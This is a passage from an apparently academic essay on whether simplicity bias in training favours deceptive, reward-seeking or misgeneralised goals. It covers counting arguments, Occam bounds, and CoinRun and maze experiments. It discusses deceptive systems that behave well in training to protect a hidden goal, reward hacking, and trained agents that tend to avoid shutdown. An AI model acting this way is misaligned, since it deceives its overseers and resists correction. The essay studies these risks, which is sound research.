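Pointers to different goals would differ in length if the network worked like a database that stored simple concepts first. In Carlsmith's illustration, pleasure takes 23 parameters (weights) and is the 15th entry, while *wabi-sabi* takes 10,000 parameters and is the 125,355th. Writing the number 15 takes four bits and writing 125,355 takes 17, so a gap of 9,977 parameters between the concepts becomes a gap of only 13 bits between the pointers. If every pointer had the same length, the gap would be zero. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on the database picture at all.

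### How many parameters does a simpler goal save?

Carlsmith makes two rough estimates for a model with a trillion parameters. One is of how many parameters it takes to store a concept such as honesty. Suppose the model uses at most 1 per cent of its capacity for concepts of this complexity and has at least 10,000 of them. That leaves at most ten billion parameters for 10,000 concepts, or a million each. A goal that took a single parameter would then save at most 999,999 parameters compared with honesty, about a millionth of the model.

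Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative, and an unabridged dictionary lists about 500,000 words. But dividing the capacity equally gives an average, and honesty may use more than that. Networks may also use the same weights for many concepts. Honesty could then involve more than a million weights, although removing it would free far fewer.

The other estimate assumes that the model already has the concept and needs only a pointer to it. Suppose the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, that could become goals. A different 50-bit string for each is enough to tell them apart, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If the simplest goal that isn't deceptive has a pointer of about average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then a deceptive goal saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

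The number of concepts hardly affects this result. A quadrillion is surely a generous estimate, since it is a thousand times the number of parameters in the model, but reducing it to 500,000 only shortens the pointer from 50 bits to 19. The assumption of average length matters more, because a code that gives some concepts very short addresses must give others longer ones, and the intended goal could have a longer one. One parameter per bit is also a guess, because nobody knows how many weights training has to change to turn a concept into a goal. Carlsmith expects a careful version of the argument to be tricky and doesn't attempt one.

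Carlsmith thinks the best argument for a simplicity advantage is that more goals are available to a deceptive system. Suppose the intended goal is at address 12,634 in the database, which takes 14 bits to write, and "get a high reward" is at 35,364, which takes 16. If some goal that would motivate deception is among the first hundred, its address takes at most 7 bits, so training could save 7 to 9 bits by producing a deceptive system.

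### Thirty bits in a billion

Suppose two systems share a world model and planner that take 10⁹ bits to describe. One has a 20-bit goal and the other a 50-bit goal, so their total lengths are 1,000,000,020 and 1,000,000,050 bits. The difference is three parts in a hundred million, which seems far too small to matter.

Now suppose training picks systems with a probability that halves for every extra bit, as in Solomonoff's method of prediction. The system with the shorter goal is then likelier by a factor of

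2^(−1,000,000,020) / 2^(−1,000,000,050) = 2³⁰,

or about a billion. The shared billion bits cancel, so they have no effect on the odds. A bias of a different form gives a completely different answer:

| How the probability of a system depends on its length L in bits | Odds in favour of the 20-bit goal |
|---|---|
| Proportional to 2^(−L) | 1,073,741,824 to 1 |
| Proportional to 2^(−L/10) | 8 to 1 |
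| Proportional to 2^(−L/100) | 1.23 to 1 |
| Proportional to 1/L | 1.00000003 to 1 |
| Unaffected by differences of less than 1,000 bits | 1 to 1 |

Whether a difference in goal length is small depends on the form of the simplicity bias. Fifty bits may be one twenty-billionth of Carlsmith's model, but if each extra bit halves a policy's probability, a fifty-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about a quadrillion.

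Carlsmith discusses two reasons why training might favour simplicity, and they suggest different rows of the table. The one he finds most compelling is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters for other work, which should increase the model's reward. If so, what matters is the share of the model that a simpler goal frees, and 50 parameters in a trillion seem unlikely to affect performance noticeably. The other reason is that random weights tend to produce simple functions before reward has any influence. In that case, each extra bit of complexity might reduce a goal's probability by a constant factor, regardless of the size of the rest of the model. The experiments with seven-bit functions found a bias of roughly this kind, but they don't show whether it distinguishes between two goals inside a model of a billion bits.

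The lengths also need to be measured independently of the odds, or "simple" just means "likely". Carlsmith called this worry "trivial simplicity". Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope share it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay for the AI Optimists blog.

### Adding up many goals

The example compares two particular goals, but we usually want to know whether a system will have any goal of a certain kind. There are 2³⁰ times as many 50-bit strings as 20-bit strings, so the number of longer goals could offset the lower probability of each one, as it did for the seven-bit functions.

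Hubinger uses this kind of reasoning in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. The comment uses letters, and the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose it takes 15 bits to specify that a system has some long-term goal and ten more to specify which one, so each such goal takes 25 bits. If the developers' intended goal takes 20 bits, it is five bits shorter than each deceptive goal and therefore 32 times as likely. But there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deceptive goals, so together they are 32 times as likely as the intended one. The intended goal can therefore be the simplest available and still be an unlikely result.

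This depends on weighting goals by length. Belrose and Pope show that counting every possibility equally leads to wrong predictions. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Nearly all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers to other sums, so equal counting predicts that the network will fail on new sums, but it generalised. Hubinger agrees that counting functions equally is a mistake and argues that weighting programs by length avoids it, because a short program that fits the data outweighs all the long ones that memorise it.

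Belrose and Pope see no reason why an argument about idealised computer programs should apply to neural networks. Hubinger answers that the mathematics can catch errors of reasoning, as a proof checker does, but can't show that the assumptions are true. The most important assumption in the example is that specifying "some long-term goal" takes fewer bits than specifying the intended goal, and nobody has measured either length in bits in a network.

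### What if the other parts differ?

Comparing a 20-bit goal with a 50-bit goal requires the other billion bits to be identical. Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) that in practice the parts of an agent tend to adapt to its goal. If the world model, planner and reward function are fully separate, we can replace any one of them and keep the others. But planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation, so developers train networks to produce good actions or value estimates directly. A policy learned for one reward may then be very bad for another. For instance, the chess network Leela-CF would need retraining before it could try to lose quickly.

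Even the world model can become specialised to one goal. When a network learns only from reward, nothing in its training favours storing facts that don't affect that reward, and it can't recover them later if its goal changes. A world model that would serve any goal has to store a lot of information that the current goal doesn't need.

This makes a comparison based on goal length very fragile. Suppose a tenth of the billion bits consists of heuristics suited to the system's goal. If the 20-bit goal needs heuristics that are longer by one part in a million, this adds 100 bits, and the system with the shorter goal is now 70 bits longer. If probability halves with each extra bit, odds of 2³⁰ to 1 in its favour become 2⁷⁰ to 1 against it. A steep bias makes small differences in length important anywhere in the network, including outside the goal.

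Carlsmith gives a reason to expect rival policies to differ outside their goals. A deceptive system has to do extra reasoning, which may need its own parameters as well as time. If that reasoning needed 51 parameters, it would cancel the largest saving that Carlsmith's estimate for pointers allows.

Belrose and Pope use a parody to show the danger of looking at one part alone. A network that memorises its training data can do something trivial on all other inputs, such as always giving the same output, whereas a network that generalises has to do something complicated. Judged by that part alone, memorising should be simpler, yet trained networks usually generalise. Carlsmith replies that fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different rule doesn't seem simple. He is right, but the same objection applies equally to comparisons of goals, because a short goal may need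 additional machinery to produce the same behaviour in training.

### Does a network have a place for its goal?

Belrose and Pope also question whether there is a goal to measure. People who compare rival goals often assume that a network has a "goal slot", whose contents can change while the machinery that pursues them stays the same. Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce such a slot, because a network trained as a whole for a task generally does better than one assembled from separately trained, reusable modules. On their view, which they call goal reductionism, a network learns many heuristics that are active in different contexts, and a goal is people's shorthand for the resulting behaviour.

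Belrose and Pope think this holds even for a system with an explicit objective inside it. In their example, a language model proposes N plans for a hospital operation, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. For small N, the behaviour depends mostly on which plans the language model tends to propose. For very large N, they expect the system to find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. "Avoid lawsuits" doesn't describe the behaviour well in either case.

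The example shows that a short label for an objective can be misleading. The score in "Choose the lowest score" comes from a classifier with perhaps millions of weights, and all of the classifier's errors are part of what the system pursues. The example is weaker evidence that the system has no goal, because with a large N the planner is extremely good at finding low scores, though low scores may not mean fewer lawsuits.

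Carlsmith takes a position between these views by distinguishing "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A clean system separates into a goal and an engine that pursues it. In a messy system, goals, beliefs and abilities are tangled together in heuristics and impulses. Human beings are probably somewhere in the middle. An experienced bond trader, for example, relies on rules of thumb that work better in the bond market than explicit reasoning about each trade, but that might fail in a cryptocurrency market.

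Carlsmith also imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse however hard he tries, because the compassion behind his goal also affects how he handles the animals. If an AI's goals and abilities are mixed in this way, changing its goal also changes how well it performs the training task, so rival policies with different goals no longer fit the training data equally well. That difference could easily outweigh any effect of goal length.

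People can often do a new task reasonably well at the first attempt by working out how to do it, which is a good reason to think that goals are more than descriptions of heuristics. They must have some reasoning ability that works for many goals, and Carlsmith expects AI systems that match people on varied tasks to have one too. Separate heuristics for each task add more complexity as the tasks become more varied, as the earlier comparison between search and stored answers showed. Explicit goals also explain human actions in a fairly ordinary sense. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith gives the example of someone who buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there and understand that the flight will take them.

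A system can have a reusable planner for the tasks people give it without having a separate component that motivates it to do them. A language model may plan a journey for one user and debug a program for the next, taking each task from the prompt, but its tendency to follow instructions could still be spread across many heuristics. Hubinger's comparison concerns this underlying motivation, so flexible planning is only indirect evidence about it.

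Millidge describes separation as a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, with fully separate parts at one extreme. Hubinger's sum is a good approximation near that extreme and becomes less useful the more a system relies on specialised heuristics. Carlsmith stresses that messiness isn't reassuring, since humans are messy and still seek power and deceive one another.

### Do more capable systems have simpler goals?

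The comparisons so far treat each goal's length as fixed. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has described an argument that goals become shorter as systems become more intelligent. He presents it as a reconstruction of ideas from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, and does not endorse it.

Ngo starts from the idea that intelligence involves finding patterns, which let a system describe the world more briefly. If the pressure toward shorter descriptions applies to everything the system represents, it applies to goals as well. Ngo then suggests that the simplest goals add up a score over many small, independent pieces of the universe. Such a goal needs no rules for how the pieces interact. It also has few limits on its scope, because a limit such as "in this room" requires a definition of a room. An extremely capable system might therefore have the goal of filling the universe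 with some tiny pattern that means nothing to people.

Training would normally prevent pressure towards simplicity from shortening a system's goal, because it would penalise the behaviour that the shorter goal produced. But a deceptive system behaves well whatever its long-term goal is, so this pressure could shorten the goal while barely affecting the system's reward.

A reader objected that Ngo uses "compressed" in two senses. A representation is compressed if a few features can describe any given scene. A goal is a function of those features, and it can be complex even when the description of each scene is short. Suppose a system has 10,000 features, of which 50 are active in a typical scene. Listing the active features takes about 700 bits, but a goal that gives each of the 10,000 features its own one-byte weight takes 80,000 bits. Ngo's conclusion therefore requires a separate pressure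 toward simplicity on the goal itself.

Another objection is that a goal can become shorter to express without changing. A system that wants to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the first ten numbers might learn the concept "even", which shortens its description of the goal but leaves its choices the same. Ngo replies that better concepts can also make an old goal harder to express. Someone who believed the earth was flat might want to reach its edge. Once they learn that the earth is round, describing that goal requires a long description of an imaginary earth, and a related goal such as going into space or reaching the poles would be much simpler. The reply is plausible for goals that depend on mistaken ideas, but it gives little reason to expect a system to abandon a goal such as honesty if its improved world model still contains the concept.

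Ngo later weakened the premise about compression. A park ranger who learns the theory of evolution could in principle forget many facts about animals and work them out again when needed, but remembering them is much quicker, so the theory organises the ranger's knowledge without reducing it. Ngo therefore proposes that intelligence makes representations more systematic. On this view, goals also become more systematic because conflicting goals are hard to act on, but a systematic set of goals could still be long.

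The conditional measure weakens the argument further. If the world model already contains the intended goal's concept, replacing it with a simpler goal shortens only the pointer to the goal. A pattern that means nothing to people might even need a longer description, because the system would have no other reason to store a concept for it. The simplest goal would more likely use a concept the world model already contains, and Carlsmith suggests "maximise hydrogen". He notes the odd implication that a system trained only to collect gold coins might end up trying to maximise hydrogen, if training selects very strongly for short goals and the path training takes doesn't matter.

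Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction and thinks concepts that were important in training may be easier to turn into goals. But that would also favour the intended goal and the reward, since both are important throughout training. A strong pressure towards short goals would also reduce a system's incentive to be deceptive, because training would keep replacing its goal with shorter ones even if it behaved well to protect that goal.

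## Which measure does the extrapolation argument need?

Training selects a whole network, and the goal may be a tiny part of it. To predict that a system will keep pursuing G, we need to compare the total complexity of a policy that pursues G with that of every other policy that would have behaved the same way in training. That complexity has to be measured under whatever inductive bias training really has. No measure discussed so far reliably ranks a policy that pursues G as simpler than both of its main rivals, a store of heuristics with no goal and a planner with a different goal.

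### The argument in three premises

Written out, the extrapolation argument runs as follows:

1. The behaviour that developers have seen fits "the system pursues G".
2. Among the policies that fit, training picks one that is cheap under its own bias.
3. A policy that pursues G everywhere is cheaper under that bias than every rival that fits.
4. So the system will pursue G in new situations.

None of the premises follows from G being short. Whether behaviour fits a goal depends on the actions, and a ten-page goal can fit them as well as a one-line goal. What training tends to pick depends on the training, and would be the same if G were longer. The last premise does concern complexity, but the complexity of whole policies. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives reinforcement learning tends to produce, notes that discussions of simplicity have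 usually meant the simplicity of the goal alone, not of all the weights involved in pursuing it.

Being the cheapest is also not enough if training merely favours cheap policies. Suppose each extra bit of cost halves a policy's probability. If C(r) is the total cost of a policy r, the chance of getting the policy that pursues G is

2^(−C(G-policy)) / Σ 2^(−C(r)),

where the sum runs over all policies that fit the training data. Now suppose 1,000 rivals fit and each costs d bits more than the G-policy. For a 95 per cent chance of G, their combined weight can be at most a nineteenth of the G-policy's, so 1,000 · 2^(−d) ≤ 1/19 and d must be at least 14.2 bits. With a million rivals, it must be at least 24.2 bits.

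Physicists who extrapolate a brief law rely on nature being simple in the way their law is, but the argument about AI systems doesn't need such an assumption. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) asks why networks that fit their training data perfectly can still do well on new data. It points out that the usual answer, that training favours simple models, doesn't explain why simple models are a good thing to favour. The extrapolation argument doesn't need that explanation because it predicts what training has produced. We only have to know what training reliably favours, even if that is a bad goal.

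Pure theory can't tell us what the bias is. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. Given any computable method that assigns probabilities to the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by always adding a bit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never learns to predict it. Every learner therefore does well on some patterns and badly on others, and only experiments can show which patterns suit a particular way of training networks. Some of what experiments show may not look like a complexity measure. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), trained agents chose between unfamiliar objects, and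 their choices depended on how salient the objects' features were and on the order of the training stages.

### Can heuristics be ruled out?

Suppose a planner, its world model and its goal take 7,200 bits, like the maze program, and the planner runs for 2²⁰ steps before each move. Training covers 10,000 kinds of situation, and a store of heuristics needs 100 bits for each, or a million bits in total, but answers within 1,000 steps. The planner's description is 992,800 bits shorter. Kt adds the logarithm of the running time, which is 20 bits for the planner and about 10 for the heuristics, so the planner's lead shrinks by only about 10 bits. If every step adds a bit, as in KT, the planner's total is 1,055,776 bits and the heuristics' total is 1,001,000, so the heuristics count as simpler.

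With 50 kinds of situation instead of 10,000, the heuristics would take 5,000 bits and be simpler than the planner even by description length. *The behavioral selection model* similarly argues that if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one narrow motive for each may be enough to earn the highest reward everywhere, and nothing in training would replace these motives with a single goal.

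Variety can also work against heuristics without any preference for short programs. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which a system either reasons about how to get reward or relies on skills specific to the current environment. If p is the probability that it reasons about reward, its expected reward is

p · (average reward when it reasons about reward) + (1 − p) · (average reward when it doesn't).

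Training raises p in an environment when reasoning about reward does better there, and the change partly carries over to similar environments. If this reasoning carries over well and the specific skills hardly do, adding environments makes the reasoning dominant even if it was very rare at first. In the simulations, the number of environments needed grew roughly as a power of the initial rarity. A table of good actions would eventually earn as much reward, but training has to fill in each entry separately.

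This result depends on assumptions that nobody has tested in a large model, including that reasoning about reward gives an advantage from the start. If the result holds, developers have a reason to expect something more general than heuristics. But the toy model favours the pursuit of reward, which may not be the G that developers inferred from the behaviour.

### Another goal that fits the same data

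A policy that plans toward a different goal is much harder to exclude, because it can use the same planner and world model. In the maze, "reach the exit" and "reach the north-east corner" differ by so few bits that changing the programming language can change which goal is simpler.

Circuit size does separate these two goals, but in the wrong direction, because the corner goal needs the smaller circuit. If the exit can be anywhere, the maze circuit needs 25 extra inputs to show where the exit is. The 24 rounds that spread outwards from the exit take 3,840 gates. A circuit for always going to the north-east corner doesn't need those inputs. It can also leave out many gates in the early rounds, because a cell more than r steps from the corner on an empty grid can't be within r steps of it in a maze. Leaving out the crossings that can't matter yet saves 640 gates, a sixth of the total. Each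 query also takes less time, so KT favours the corner too. The saving would be far larger for an agent that sees photographs, since it wouldn't need to recognise exits.

Many rivals of this kind concern reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means. It argues that several neighbouring goals are plausible for the same two reasons. One is to gain influence over how the finished system behaves, which in training usually means getting a high reward. *The behavioral selection model* describes a test in which seeking reward and seeking influence lead to different behaviour. Developers credibly offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that wants reward accepts, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it, while one that wants influence declines.

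According to the essay, simplicity and speed favour different motives, just as one favours search and the other favours stored heuristics. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its scoring, can come from any of several motives that would lead to different behaviour after training.

The table gives each measure's verdict on the two kinds of rival to a planner that pursues G.

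| Measure | Heuristics with no goal | Planner with another goal that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Excludes them if training is varied and the situations share little | Leaves it standing, because only the goals' lengths differ |
| Conditional description length, given the planner and world model | Excludes them, but only by assuming that the network has a planner | Leaves it standing, with a difference of a few bits |
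| Kt and the speed priors | Exclude them in nearly the same cases as description length | Leave it standing |
| KT | Leaves them standing, and often favours them, when planning is slow | Excludes it if it needs much extra reasoning; favours it if it needs less |
| Time limit or fixed depth | Leaves them standing; excludes the planner itself if it can't finish | Leaves it standing if both planners finish |
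| Circuit size | Leaves them standing unless a fast planner exists | Favours it if it can ignore inputs that G requires |
| Learning coefficient | No general result | No general result |

The learning coefficient λ at least has the right form, because it belongs to the weights of the whole network. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory behind it to reinforcement learning. The quantity that plays the part of a loss there is regret, the amount by which a policy's expected reward falls short of the best available. After n recorded attempts at the task, the cost of a policy is approximately

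n · regret + λ · log n,

and the probability of landing near that policy falls exponentially with this cost. Between two policies with no regret, only λ counts. A difference of 1 in λ after a million attempts gives odds of a million to one.

The theory predicts that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, and an agent trained in a small grid world did so in stages. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues later found, in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), that the weights kept getting simpler after the policy had almost stopped changing. So λ distinguishes between networks that behave alike, which a measure of the input-output function can't do. But nobody has yet compared λ for a planner and a store of heuristics in a large model, so the table's last row is empty.

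### How many examples does a short goal need?

One theorem does connect the length of a policy to how well it performs on new examples. Suppose a learner sees m situations, drawn independently from a fixed source, and ends up with a policy that takes the right action in all of them. Let K be the policy's length in bits, in a code that somebody fixed before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

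error ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where the error is the chance that the policy acts wrongly in the next situation from the same source. This is the Occam bound. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, include the standard proof, which takes three steps.

A policy that errs with probability ε gets all m independent examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If ε equals the right-hand side of the bound for a policy of length K, the chance that a policy with at least this error rate passes every example is at most δ · 2^(−K). The chance that any such policy passes is at most the sum of these chances over all policies. In a code where no description is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−K) sum to at most 1, so the total is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that passes has an error rate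 within its own bound.

For an error of 1 per cent and a confidence of 95 per cent, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. If training only has to find a 50-bit goal, K ln 2 is about 34.7, so the bound requires (34.7 + 3)/0.01, or about 3,800 examples. If training has to find a policy of 10⁹ bits, the bound requires about 7 × 10¹⁰ examples. At a thousand examples a second, the first set would take about four seconds and the second more than two years.

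Hubinger's comparison uses the smaller figure, K(goal | world model, planner), which can be justified if the world model and planner came from other data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains that the code can be any that doesn't depend on the data, and uses the description length of a policy given the network's design. A world model and planner that came from other data can be treated as given in the same way.

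The bound has three conditions. The examples must be new, not the ones the world model was learned from. They must also be independent of one another, which the forty moves of one chess game are not. Finally, training must leave the shared parts unchanged, or K has to include the changes. If adapting a model to a new task adds a million bits of information to its weights, the bound requires about 69 million examples instead of 3,800.

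Real systems rarely get every example right. For those, Wilson gives a version in which the error is at most the observed error plus

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

To keep this extra term to one percentage point, a 50-bit goal needs about 190,000 examples and a 10⁹-bit policy needs about 3.5 × 10¹². The length that matters can be far smaller than a model's stored file. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first nontrivial generalization guarantees for pretrained language models, working with models of nearly a billion parameters. This required extreme compression, so they described each model with a much smaller set of numbers. Larger models were more compressible than smaller ones and had better guarantees.

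The bound is only an upper limit, so a system can do well with far fewer examples than the bound requires. It also doesn't help in choosing a measure, because any measure C can replace K if the numbers 2^(−C) sum to at most 1. Adding a penalty for running time only makes that sum smaller, so the condition still holds.

### Why the bound says nothing about unfamiliar situations

Suppose the maze training set has 3,800 examples, all with the exit in the north-east corner. An agent that seeks the exit and one that seeks the corner both act correctly in every example. If each goal takes 50 bits, each agent has the same guarantee of at most 1 per cent error in mazes from the same source. When the exit moves, one of the agents goes the wrong way. This does not contradict the theorem, because the guarantee for both agents covers only the kind of mazes used in training.

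Yang and colleagues show how a preference for short rules can make this worse. They compare two ways of running a language model on a problem with several parts. In one, the model reads everything it has written so far. In the other, it starts each part without the earlier text and passes back only the answer. Reading everything does little harm on problems like those in training, since the model can learn to ignore what it doesn't need. But if a leftover number elsewhere in the text happens to equal the right answer throughout training, copying that number is a shorter rule than solving the problem. The simplicity bias then leads the model to copy, even though it is capable of the correct rule. They prove that a model can be perfect on whole texts from the training source and still fail when it gets one part of the problem alone.

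A similar fault can go unnoticed outside arithmetic. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray rather than signs of the disease.

A guarantee extends a little way beyond the training data. If no situation is more than c times as common in the new setting as it was in training, the error can grow by a factor of at most c. A 1 per cent error becomes at most 10 per cent if c is 10, but if c is 100 the bound is 100 per cent, which rules nothing out. If the new setting includes a situation that never came up in training, no finite c exists and the guarantee doesn't apply.

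A few examples on which the rivals disagree can therefore be worth more than any number on which they agree. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe a learner that minimises

L + N · D,

where L is the length of its rule in bits, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits it takes to record each correct answer using that rule. Imagine that "reach the exit" costs 50 bits more than "reach the corner", perhaps because the agent has to recognise exits. The exit is somewhere else in one maze out of 10,000, and each such maze costs the corner-seeking rule 10 extra bits. D is then 0.001 for that rule and zero for the other, so the exit becomes the cheaper goal after 50,000 mazes, of which about five had a different exit. If the exit never moves, D is zero for both and no amount of data makes up the 50 bits.

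More data can also lead a learner away from a good rule. Marty and colleagues consider a complex rule that identifies which environment an example comes from and exploits that environment's peculiarities. With enough data, the rule's better fit outweighs its extra length, so the learner prefers it, though it may fail in an environment absent from the training data. Networks trained on altered images of handwritten digits changed which features they relied on, broadly as the theory predicted. The premise that the G-policy has the best combination of length and fit can thus be true at one stage of training and false at another, while the length of G stays the same.

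### Every goal that fits the training data

One can ask what most of the remaining candidate goals have in common instead of looking for the simplest one. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, takes this approach. Its training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action was the best one in every state it visited during training. Rewards for states outside training don't affect membership, so one can rearrange them freely.

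Krakovna and Kramar apply this to an agent that can shut down in a new situation or carry on. A goal might favour shutdown because it gives 5 points for the shutdown state and 1 point for another state that the agent could visit repeatedly. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent gets 1 point for shutting down or 5 points on every visit to the other state, so it should carry on. If there are n states that the agent could keep revisiting, each goal that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that favour carrying on. Hence at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 99 per cent if n is 99.

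The proof assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that rewards are never negative, that the agent cares enough about later rewards, and that it can't return from the new situation to any state it knew in training. It also assumes that every compatible goal is equally likely. Suppose instead that simpler goals are more likely, with each extra bit needed to specify a goal halving its probability. Specifying one of n swaps takes about log₂ n bits, plus perhaps c bits for the instruction to swap. Each swapped goal is then at least 1/(n · 2^c) times as probable as the original, and all n together are at least 1/2^c times as probable. If c is 10, the argument guarantees only that goals favouring survival are at least about a thousandth as probable as those favouring shutdown. They may well be far more probable than that, but counting swaps no longer shows it.

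Critics also object that a network may not represent a reward function, so there may be nothing in it for training to choose from this set. Defenders answer that a policy can be the best one for some reward function even if no part of the network stores that function, just as colliding objects conserve momentum without representing the law. The critics reply that one can always find such a function afterwards, and that what matters is whether it predicts behaviour. They are right that goals chosen at random predict it poorly. If the exit moves and each of the 25 cells is equally likely to have the highest reward, the agent has a 4 per cent chance of heading for the exit and the same chance of heading for the old corner. Yet one would expect one of those two outcomes, because both were closely connected to reward throughout training. Krakovna accepts that the set doesn't predict which goal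 an agent will pursue in new situations, and maintains only that it can predict a tendency to seek power.

Whether the network stores a reward matters little for the extrapolation argument, as long as it behaves in new situations as if it did, but it matters more for the claim that such a policy is simple. A planner and a goal together have a short description because the same few lines apply in every situation. If the network contains no such planner and goal, the reward function that fits its behaviour everywhere could be as long as a description of the behaviour itself, and the short G that fitted the training data would be only the part of that function that observers had seen.

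### Do capabilities generalise further than goals?

The alignment researchers Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky have claimed that once an AI system's capabilities start to generalise far beyond training, they will generalise further than its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers want. One argument is that capabilities have a much shorter description than alignment does. General intelligence may rest on simple laws, but there seems to be no simple law for doing what a particular person means. A training process that favours short programs would then produce general competence before good intentions.

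How plausible this is depends on the measure. A brute-force planner is surely shorter than a description of human wishes, but it is too slow for anyone to use. Practical competence takes a vast amount of knowledge and heuristics, and a pointer to a goal is short by comparison. Training costs show a similar gap. Developers spent millions of dollars training the language model GPT-3 and only thousands on teaching it to summarise text as people preferred. This is evidence that redirecting a capable model is cheap on familiar tasks, but not that the new direction lasts on unfamiliar ones.

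A better argument is that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. An agent with a false belief about walls bumps into them whatever its goal is, which gives training an error to correct. But if a wrong goal produces the right behaviour in training, there is no error to correct. Training therefore eliminates most rivals to a good world model but leaves many rivals to the intended goal. One reply is that developers also train on human preferences, which discourages bad behaviour just as collisions discourage false beliefs. That helps to the extent that the preference data are varied and accurate. But this feedback is less reliable than collisions with walls, because people who rate a system's answers sometimes approve of misleading ones.

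Supporters of the claim also cite human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction and produced the intelligence that took people to the moon, yet many people choose to have few children or none. Sceptics answer that evolution could only shape more immediate wants, such as food, status, sex and care for children, and that most people still have those. The example is hard to judge because whether it supports the claim depends on whether reproduction or these immediate wants count as the target.

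Finally, supporters argue that there is essentially one way to be generally capable, and that the same abilities can serve almost any goal. A system like that would be a planner with a replaceable goal, which is the kind of rival that the measures failed to exclude. Sceptics doubt that ideal planning is computationally feasible, and expect that in feasible systems, abilities won't be cleanly separate from goals. If those abilities are mostly heuristics tied to the training tasks, a system's competence and its apparent goal would tend to break down together in unfamiliar situations.

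## Do trained agents carry a goal or a set of habits into new situations?

Researchers can test whether an agent has learned a goal or a set of habits by changing its surroundings after training. An agent that relies on habits should become clumsy where they no longer fit, while one that plans should stay competent, even if it pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Agents in simple video games have stayed competent and gone to the wrong place, some networks have learned to plan without a built-in planner, and one language model came to follow whatever it believed its grader wanted. But none of these experiments measured the complexity of the competing goals beforehand, so they can't show whether simplicity determined the outcome.

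### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their abilities but appeared to pursue a different goal from the one that had earned them reward.

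An agent running to the right touches many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with training on 100,000 levels. Its agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving past it.

For a network that sees only pixels, "go right" is plausibly simpler than "get the coin", because it doesn't require recognising coins. The maze circuit for a fixed corner was smaller than the one for a marked exit for the same reason. But this is a judgement about the task, since the network itself wasn't measured. Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why a substitute goal may be easier to learn: it may depend on simpler features, or it may provide feedback more often. They infer from the agents'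 behaviour that moving right was the easier goal. We can't tell from the experiment which reason applies, because moving right can also provide more frequent feedback, as an agent can make progress to the right at every step but reaches the coin only once in a level.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agents far more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) placed coins throughout the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and their agent then handled coins placed anywhere. So if "go right" had a simplicity advantage, a little contrary evidence outweighed it, as in the earlier example of an exit that rarely moves.

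Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment very close to the maze example, with a mouse that always found its cheese in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. A little variety in the cheese's position during training did not fix this, and the agent kept relying on location until the cheese was spread over quite a large region around the corner. Perhaps the mistake hurt performance too little to be corrected, because a mouse that goes to the corner first and then looks around for nearby cheese loses only a few steps.

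### A goal or a direction?

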